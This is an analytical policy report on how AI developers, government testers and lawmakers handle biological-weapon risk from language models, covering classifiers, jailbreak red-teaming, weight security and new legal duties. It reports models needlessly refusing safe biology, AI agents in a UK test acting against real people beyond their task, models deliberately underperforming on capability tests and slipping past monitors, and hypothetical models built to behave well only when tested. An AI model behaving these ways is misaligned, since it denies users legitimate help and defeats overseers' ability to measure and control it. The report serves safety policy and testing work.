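The company launched the model with filters, usage monitoring and penalties for abusive accounts. It justified the launch with an internal safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had found. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case. The company did not publish figures on how well the safeguards worked in testing, so its decision is the hardest of the three for outsiders to assess.

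### How the safeguards work

All three companies assumed that making a weapon would take a long time and many questions. On that assumption, a safeguard can miss some harmful answers, but it must keep someone from reliably getting good help and detect them while they are trying.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI followed the approach in its June post and sorted biological content into three categories: weapons, high-risk dual-use work and general science. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compared the scheme to traffic lights. On prompts written by biologists with experience of breaking safeguards, ChatGPT agent answered safely 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier o4-mini.

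Users can get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, a request phrased so that the model answers despite its training. The companies therefore add classifiers, separate AI models that check the conversation. To build its classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had AI generate example conversations for each, and trained a language model to tell them apart. The classifiers check both the user's messages and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of answers as Claude writes them. At launch they covered only biological weapons.

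OpenAI does this in two stages. A fast filter decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which category the answer belongs in and whether the user may see it. This keeps the slower check away from most conversations. OpenAI published test results for both stages:

| Check | What OpenAI tested it on | Share of target content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
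|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter for biology | Conversations resembling ordinary traffic | 96% | 74% |
| Reasoning model for dangerous content | Deliberately difficult cases | 84% | 65% |

These figures help explain why the companies worry less about single answers than about persistent attackers. Suppose the layers fail independently. The two checks together miss a dangerous answer with probability

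1 − (0.96 × 0.84) ≈ 0.2.

The model gives an unsafe answer to about 12% of the hardest prompts, and the checks miss about 20% of those answers. About one in 42 of the hardest prompts (0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024) would therefore get a dangerous answer through. Someone who needed ten such answers would have to make about 420 attempts, and the checks would catch about 40 other dangerous answers along the way, any of which could lead to a ban.

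The figures come from different test sets, so this is only a rough illustration of the risk. A "universal" jailbreak, one method that works nearly every time, makes the layers fail together, so the attacker no longer has to send hundreds of suspicious requests. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and offered selected researchers rewards for finding them.

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, 16 biologists tried to break its safeguards, making 179 submissions. OpenAI found that 16 of these submissions exceeded its internal risk limits, and it either fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing and warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure. It still found ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models it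 had tested.

When somebody finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic plans to have an AI generate many variations of it and to train a classifier to block them all within days or weeks. Until then, monitoring and account enforcement have to cover the gap. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate checks after conversations end. OpenAI tested its automated scans and human review on two days of its testers' traffic. The scans flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. A careful attacker would probably be harder to spot than a professional tester trying to trigger the system.

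The same safeguards would also block scientists who study dangerous viruses for good reasons, so both companies planned exemptions. Anthropic switches off some of its classifiers for organisations it already knows, after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It keeps monitoring them and can switch the classifiers back on. Under OpenAI's plan, vetted customers would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons.

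These safeguards fail if someone steals the model weights and runs the model elsewhere, so ASL-3 included more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software.

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of these controls. Weights are very large files, so a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice a theft. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) over a connection of one gigabit per second in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than nine days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and had not yet made them as tight as it wanted.

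The companies also named threats their safeguards were not meant to stop. According to Anthropic, ASL-3 does not aim to block commonly available facts, jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons. The ASL-3 security standard excludes states that specifically target the company, insiders who have or can request access to the weights, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would add little to what such groups can already do. That is plausible for the groups themselves, but it does not address the possibility that they pass stolen weights to others.

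### Whether it was worth acting early

The best argument for acting early is that developers need practice to get safeguards right. Anthropic expected the first version of its safeguards to have flaws, and wanted to find them while the danger was still uncertain. By September 2026 the company had concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help a novice make a known weapon, and it had been running its classifiers for about 16 months. If it had waited for proof of the danger, it would still have been building them when it needed them.

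The costs are harder to assess because the companies published little about them. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate" but gave no number. It did report that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need.

Refusals of legitimate work are probably the larger drawback. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content even though this meant more false alarms, and its testers flagged 25 cases in which the model was needlessly cautious about safe biology. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google DeepMind's automated test of following instructions while remaining safe, partly because it refused harmless requests. However, that test covers every kind of sensitive content, so the result is weak evidence of how biologists in particular are affected.

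False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in ordinary use than in OpenAI's difficult test, because real attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 conversations about biology include 100 dangerous ones. A monitor that catches 84 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 999 false alarms, so about twelve of every thirteen flags would be mistakes. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's model cards don't give the number of researchers turned away, and neither does Anthropic's ASL-3 report, so it is unclear how much these false alarms matter.

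The companies' decisions also had no outside check. OpenAI based its decision on an internal report and published only a summary. Its evidence included a study in which people without a biology background took quizzes on two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent, whose safeguards were on. Scores barely differed, but OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect. It still cited the result as a reason to think that users could not piece together dangerous information a little at a time.

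Even publishing safety information was optional. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised model card, and that OpenAI had published its safety report on an earlier product weeks late. When ChatGPT agent came out, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted Transformer's remark that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". By September 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) was reporting growing calls for government review of new models to replace voluntary consultation.

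On balance, acting early seems to have been right in 2025, mainly because the filters were narrow. Until that September, Anthropic applied its classifiers only to the Opus 4 family, and a scientist whose request they blocked could often use another model. The case for acting early weakens as filters cover more of biology and more of the models scientists use, and both happened in 2026.

### Specialised models and vetted scientists

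Developers designed their 2025 safeguards to keep novices from recreating known weapons. At the time, Anthropic was confident that its models could not help a sophisticated scientist much. It later lost that confidence and released Claude Fable 5 with much broader limits, covering a wide range of dual-use research questions. These limits catch more potential misuse but also affect many more ordinary biologists, so vetted access has become far more important than when the companies offered it as an exemption for a few specialists.

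OpenAI built a separate model for life-science research, GPT-Rosalind, which it offers through trusted access. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI announced that it would pay for access for approved developers who build defences such as early-warning systems, and would extend access to selected US government and allied partners. The users it named include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments for new biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. The developer programme is open to qualified applicants worldwide.

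Vetting shifts attention from the request to the person making it, which suits dual-use research. But it favours people at well-known institutions, and a capable scientist at a small laboratory may struggle to prove they are trustworthy. It also makes the model's safety depend on the security of every approved customer, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced its plans in 2025.

Restricting a specialised model may not be enough if a general one can operate biological software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general model and biological software together may have abilities that are not apparent when developers test each separately. A company that vets users of its biology model therefore also has to consider what its general model can do with tools that anyone can download.

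### Working scientists who got around the controls

In September 2026, Anthropic published what was, as far as it knew, the first detailed public account by an AI company of possible biological weapons-related misuse of its own service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists, rather than novices, used Claude for research with dangerous potential. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm. Most of the work had a plausible medical or scientific purpose, and some had links to state or military institutions.

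The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they got around the restriction by using intermediaries or disguising their location. When Anthropic banned one group's accounts, the operator returned within days. One intermediary also took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model, an example of how the least careful developer can weaken other developers' safeguards.

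The classifiers did fairly well at what Anthropic had built them for. In one case, they blocked the requests that first drew the company's attention. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous virus, but only on the company's weakest models. One of these was Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic thought this researcher got mostly clerical help and some help with study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the safeguards reduced how much AI contributed to the work, though they did not stop it.

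In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through because it fell outside the narrow range they covered. One user had a recent model, Claude Opus 5, draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Two others worked on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably infer intent in such technical work, and that advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only through programmes for trusted users. It also argued that companies need to keep some record of conversations to detect misuse, which customers who pay for privacy will dislike.

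These cases are better evidence that people want this kind of help than that the help is dangerous. Anthropic did not see them as a sign that Claude was about to enable a biological attack. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considered adversarial, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company selected the cases, withheld the details that would let others check them, and has a commercial interest in keeping some of these users away from its models. None of the five cases involved Fable 5, so they do not test its broader limits. But they show that the threat scenario of 2025, in which a novice asks for help with a known weapon, left out people who already had the training and the laboratory.

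### xAI, Meta and models with published weights

Some developers rely on simpler measures. For Grok 4 Fast, released in September 2025, xAI put a basic refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that this greatly reduced harmful answers and that the company placed extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. A system prompt takes little effort to write and update. But it works only if the model follows it, so a jailbreak can defeat it, whereas a separate classifier might still catch the answer. The policy also told the model to refuse requests that showed "clear intent" to cause serious harm, and none of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases would have been likely to show such intent.

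Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the weights of leading models. If one of them had concluded, like Anthropic, that it could not rule out the danger, it could not have responded in the same way and still published the weights. All three were among the developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial, so there was less public evidence about whether their models needed stronger safeguards.

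Most of the safeguards described here run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without classifiers or monitoring, has no account to ban, and does not need to apply for vetted access. Controls against theft serve no purpose once the weights are published. Trained refusals come with the model, but users can remove them with fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its ASL-3 standard that, for this reason, it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights to pass the required tests.

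OpenAI could patch a weakness after launch, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies if it later learns that the model is dangerous. It therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before release than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The developer can fine-tune the model itself to see what an attacker could get out of it, remove dangerous material from the training data, or keep the weights private.

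Scientists can study open models, use them without sending sensitive data to a company, and avoid vetting that might deny them access. For a model well below the dangerous level, these benefits come with little biological risk. But developers have become less sure which models are well below that level.

Even if a company guards its model's weights, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of its answers and training a new model to imitate them. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the answers leave through the normal service. Anthropic also found that a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers were about biology. The company has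 an obvious interest in discouraging competitors from copying its models, but it is right that a copy does not inherit Claude's safeguards and has only those its new developer adds.

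## Testing models inside government: the United States and the United Kingdom

The companies that released the strongest models of 2025 also ran most of the tests behind their decisions, or chose who ran them. Governments can test the same models, and their testers have some advantages that companies can't easily get. To judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct and whether it matters, a tester may need to know what old weapons programmes learned or what a particular group is trying to build. Much of that information is classified, but government testers can be given access to it. They also have no model to sell, although a government that wants its AI industry to grow is not perfectly neutral either. And they can give the same tests to several companies' models, whereas each developer writes its own tests and marks them in its own way.

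### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

By early 2024 the US and UK governments had each set up an AI safety institute to test models, and in 2025 both removed "safety" from the name. On 14 February, UK ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. On 3 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and biosecurity was still among the risks it would test for. Lutnick also told it to resist foreign rules that burden American technology, so CAISI now both tests American companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

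The British institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing, still covers models that could copy themselves, models that underperform on purpose, and people who use chatbots for emotional support.

In 2025 neither body could require developers to provide unreleased models. The US institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release, and CAISI continued to work with both companies. Hopkins describes CAISI's agreements as voluntary and its evaluations as unclassified, so CAISI needs help from other agencies for tests that depend on classified knowledge. UK AISI also tests models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and works with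 companies and national security officials on what it finds. Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public.

In late 2024, the US and UK bodies jointly published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which included biology. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek concentrated on general performance, security flaws and censorship. UK AISI's December 2025 trends report contains much more on biology but does not compare named models.

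### The AI Action Plan, recommendation by recommendation

CAISI has a large part in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The plan makes these recommendations on biosecurity and model testing:

| Recommendation | Who leads | What would give it force |
|---|---|---|
| Make institutions with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | Nobody named | Conditions on grants |
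| Help DNA suppliers share data about suspicious customers | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Suppliers' cooperation |
| Build and update tests for national security risks | CAISI, with security agencies and research institutions | Agency budgets |
| Test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | CAISI, with expert agencies | Agreements with developers |
| Examine rival countries' AI for security flaws and hidden behaviour | CAISI, with security agencies | Little needed if the weights are public |
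| Recruit leading AI researchers | Commerce, Energy and Defense departments and intelligence agencies | Agency budgets |
| Publish guidance for agencies that run their own tests | NIST, including CAISI | None, as it is guidance |
| Improve the science of measuring AI | NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Research budgets |
| Hold meetings on testing at least twice a year | CAISI | Agencies' willingness to attend |
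| Build secure places to try out AI systems | Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Research budgets |
| Develop shared measurement methods with industry | Commerce Department, through a NIST consortium | Members' cooperation |

The White House listed all of these as "Recommended Policy Actions", and publishing them gave no agency a new legal power. The wording is much firmer on DNA than on AI models. The White House wanted to "require" DNA screening and to enforce it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", so a university laboratory could lose a grant for buying from a supplier that did not screen. It wanted CAISI to test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, so even the developer of the country's most capable model could decline to take part.

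Progress is easiest to track when the work produces a public document. A May 2025 executive order called for a new DNA screening framework by 1 August 2025, and the White House issued its screening policy in November 2026, more than 15 months after that deadline. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek about ten weeks after the plan. Testing of American models was still voluntary in September 2026. Most of the other recommendations have no deadline, and hiring and classified test-building leave little public record, so outsiders cannot easily judge their progress.

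The plan's testing recommendations refer to "frontier AI systems", which may leave out biological design tools. Hopkins suggests that CAISI offer to test the very few of these tools that pose comparable risks, and choose them by their training data and how easily they work with other models as well as by size. One candidate is Evo 2, a DNA model from February 2025 that took 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations to train, about 22 times the threshold for biological models in the Biden administration's revoked order. Testing only the largest models would miss it, because that figure is one forty-fourth of the order's threshold for general models.

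The plan also recommends exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. The data could make such tools more capable. Hopkins supports the idea but wants the programme to exclude potential pandemic pathogens or secure any data with dangerous uses.

### What UK AISI found about biology

By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its main biology test has over 280 open-ended questions about designing experiments, laboratory techniques and the output of biological software. Biologists with PhDs scored 38%. Models scored roughly 23% in 2022, but by 2025 the best ones scored roughly 61%.

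Models also did well when the questions resembled problems that come up during an experiment:

| Biology test | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 38% | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting in text | 44% | A little over 80% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts from mid-2025 |

The photograph tests are the most relevant to novices because the testers wrote the questions as a beginner might ask them, with pictures of things like a contaminated dish. This avoids one objection to the Virology Capabilities Test, which is that an expert has already put its questions into technical terms. But a beginner still has to think to take a photograph, which many people in the Active Site trial never did.

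Models were weaker at completing the design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases from a general description, but they struggled to produce a finished design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

UK AISI also ran a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Like the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices working at a screen, this is an odds ratio, so the practical gain depends on how often people succeed without AI. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, more than three times as many. If 40% had succeeded, about 76%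 of the AI group would have, less than twice as many. The institute did not publish the success rates, so the size of the gain is unclear.

The two ratios are close, which is good evidence that AI helps novices with written biology tasks. UK AISI tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, which makes its scores for written work more credible. However, trained people can follow protocols that a beginner could not.

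The AI Security Institute has weaker evidence from novices in the laboratory. It reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not publish success rates or a comparison with people who had no AI. The people who asked the most questions may have been the most persistent, and Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success among novices growing cells. The institute's results are compatible with that trial's main finding, since novices could succeed with AI even if it did not make success much more likely. Active Site also saw signs that AI users needed fewer attempts at some tasks.

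The institute also tested safeguards and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known method that got one leading model to answer questions about biological misuse. Another leading model, released six months later, took an expert more than seven hours and required a new method, roughly a fortyfold increase in effort. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

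More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. In a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models, and the institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences. It also cites estimates that the best models with public weights trailed the best private ones by four to eight months. If that holds for biology, good safeguards on a leading model delay an attacker by only months. Governments could still use that time to improve DNA screening or prepare for outbreaks.

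Some developers of biological design tools publish only part of a tool's design, sometimes to prevent misuse. In 2026 the AI Security Institute began to examine whether such restrictions would last. The institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, an evaluation it built with SecureBio to measure whether AI coding agents can recreate such a tool from limited public information. If they can, withholding the original offers less protection than its developer expects.

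### MI5's warning

Tests of models cannot measure how many people want to cause harm, the *N* in the earlier formula, but intelligence agencies may know something about that. On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual threat speech. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens.

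MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. But CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that McCallum believed AI's potential to help make biological weapons had not yet been realised. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI.

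The speech is evidence that a well-informed agency takes the risk seriously. It is weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because press accounts of the speech mention no biological case and the public cannot see the intelligence behind it. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who sees states and well-resourced groups as the more immediate concern because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and materials, equipment and delivery remain obstacles. Her disagreement with McCallum is again about novice and expert uplift. McCallum's position suggests more trials with beginners, while hers suggests trials with trained scientists.

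McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Combining their expertise makes sense because assessing the threat requires knowing both what models can do and who might use them. McCallum wanted the centre to give government "a single version of the truth". That could stop departments from choosing whichever estimate suits them, but a single estimate of such an uncertain risk could also hide disagreement unless the centre reports the range of views.

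### What government testers cannot do

A company that agrees to a test can influence the terms, including which version of the model the testers get, how long they have, and whether they can turn off the safeguards. It can also agree to tests of some risks but not others. Anthropic, for example, disclosed no outside biology test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

Testers who find a serious problem can tell the company, and perhaps a minister, but they can't stop the release. The UK government describes UK AISI's work as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decision with the company.

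UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outside scientists cannot repeat the tests or look for errors in the questions. It also uses AI models to mark some of the answers, and acknowledges that checking the reliability of this marking is still a significant part of its work. In its jailbreak comparison, the institute identifies the two models only as A and B, so customers can't tell which company's model was jailbroken in ten minutes. The public therefore gets little benefit from the comparison across companies, which is one of the main reasons for having a government tester.

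Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. But an institute could say which models it tested, when it received them, what access it had and whether the developer fixed the problems, without publishing anything useful to an attacker. The danger of revealing the biology is a much stronger reason for secrecy than the embarrassment a company might suffer.

Both institutes also depend on a small group of experts in both AI and biology, whom AI companies can usually pay more. UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had recruited people from around the world with direct experience of frontier AI. In the United States, Hopkins urged agencies to hire people with expertise in both AI and biology rather than generalists, and pointed out that the plan's training section focuses on trades such as electricians and ventilation technicians. CAISI's staff would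 also have to handle the plan's other requests, such as checking Chinese models for censorship and helping agencies prepare for AI failures.

Testing can go wrong in ways that use up this scarce time. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams had to work on the repairs. The incident did not involve biology, but biological tests need similar precautions because they increasingly give agents software and online databases.

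A model might also behave differently when someone is testing it. UK AISI found that models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when told to, sometimes subtly enough that automated monitors missed it, although it had no evidence of models doing so without being told to. Hopkins worries that a hostile state could build a model to behave well during CAISI's tests and later give a scientist instructions for something more dangerous than they asked for. Repeating tests after release helps a little, but could still miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare request triggers.

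### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary testing can still change a model before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example, though the tester was a private organization rather than a government. SecureBio received OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, including versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. Four days later, it reported that a version without the external filters rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new model refused every such request even without the filters. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

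Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of defence. The corrected model was ready 11 days after first access. A formal regulator might have needed longer than that just to agree on what access it was entitled to. Companies may also share more with a tester that cannot punish them, including unprotected versions they would be reluctant to give to an agency building a legal case.

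Voluntary agreements also lasted in the United States. The Biden administration's reporting requirement lost its legal basis in a single day in January 2025, but the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under a president who opposed the executive order behind that requirement. The agreements survived partly because they suited both sides. Companies get expert criticism at little cost and can tell customers that a government has examined their models.

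This argument is weaker for companies that don't already want to find their own faults. A developer that expects a bad result or is in a hurry can refuse access, or offer it too late for the findings to matter. If that developer publishes its model's weights, CAISI or UK AISI can test the model the next day without permission, but by then nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

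## Turning company promises into legal duties

A company can refuse a voluntary test or rewrite its own safety framework. In 2025 the European Union, California and New York turned some company promises into legal duties, and China issued new guidance. The EU and the two states require a developer to decide for itself what would be too dangerous, write that down, act on it and report some of what it finds. None of the four set a biology test that every model must pass.

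| Rule | Who it covers | Biological harm | Main duties | Largest penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, normally those above 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | Assess and reduce the risk, report to the regulator, publish a summary where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
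| California's SB 53 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, leading to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
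| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a registration statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | AI developers and users in general | Misuse of knowledge about biological and other weapons | Advice only | None | September 2025, as guidance |

### The EU code of practice

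The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way. CSET expected regulators to assume that companies following the code were complying with the law, but the code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

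All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines CBRN risk to include both making it easier for malicious people to attempt an attack and making an attack more harmful. The definition therefore covers help to novices and to experts, as well as accidents, which the companies' own 2025 commitments mostly neglected.

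A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not reached, and estimate when one of its models will reach the next tier. It must then test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back, restrict or recall the model.

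The company still chooses the tiers, but it has to defend its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. In its Model Report, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the answers. The public gets at most a summary, published only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

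### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain their capability thresholds and safeguards, and follow the framework. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. This is the main change from 2024, when a company that broke such a promise risked only damage to its reputation.

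The biological part of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), depends on the phrase "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give a novice, or help that would be useful to an expert, and the law leaves each company to interpret it. It doesn't seem to cover accidents in legitimate laboratories, because nobody there is making a weapon.

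California's law does not count information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. This rule is stricter than the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which let each company take its rivals' models into account.

New York nearly went further with the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She approved it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk's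 *New York joins California* reports, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The new office will in practice decide whether that wording makes frameworks more specific.

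### China's guidance

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists, and it recommends keeping sensitive material from these fields out of training data. This safeguard would still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, which matters in China because many of its leading models are open. But the framework is advisory and sets no computing threshold, reporting deadline or fine.

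China's binding rules focus on harms other than weapons. Under measures from 2023, many public chatbots need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch, an official check that the American states lack. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654, describes how to test such services, and most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. Neither the standard nor the framework requires developers to publish what they find about biological risks.

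### What one developer would owe

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a company finds that its new model may give novices serious help with a biological weapon. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion, has signed the EU code, and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model. It plans to release the model on 1 March.

Under EU rules, the company can't proceed after this finding until it judges the risk acceptable, so it would probably have to add safeguards and test again. It should already have told the Commission about the model, because the AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a developer learning that a model will pass the computing threshold. The company must approve its framework by 15 February, two weeks before release, and give the AI Office the Model Report by 1 March. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim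 report by that date and the full report by 22 March, 15 business days later.

California may not learn of a model's dangers before the company releases it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. These summaries might omit dangers that arise only once the public has access. On 1 March the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers, but it may redact details to protect public safety. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. Employees who assess such risks can also report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Such a report may be the only way the state learns of the danger early.

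New York's law imposes nearly the same duties, except that companies send the summaries to the new office. A company must also file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops or operates the model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

If the company's framework requires it to hold the model back, releasing it anyway would break the law in both states. But the company could loosen the framework on 1 February and release the model on 1 March. Both states allow 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so the public might not see them until 3 March, two days after the release. The code gives the AI Office access to the new version within five business days, early enough for officials to object before the release.

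What the company owes after release depends on what goes wrong:

| What the company learns | Brussels | Sacramento | Albany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can get past the safeguards, but nobody is hurt | An updated Model Report, if this undermines the case for release | No incident report | No incident report |
| Someone has stolen the weights, but nobody is hurt | A report within 5 days | No incident report | No incident report |
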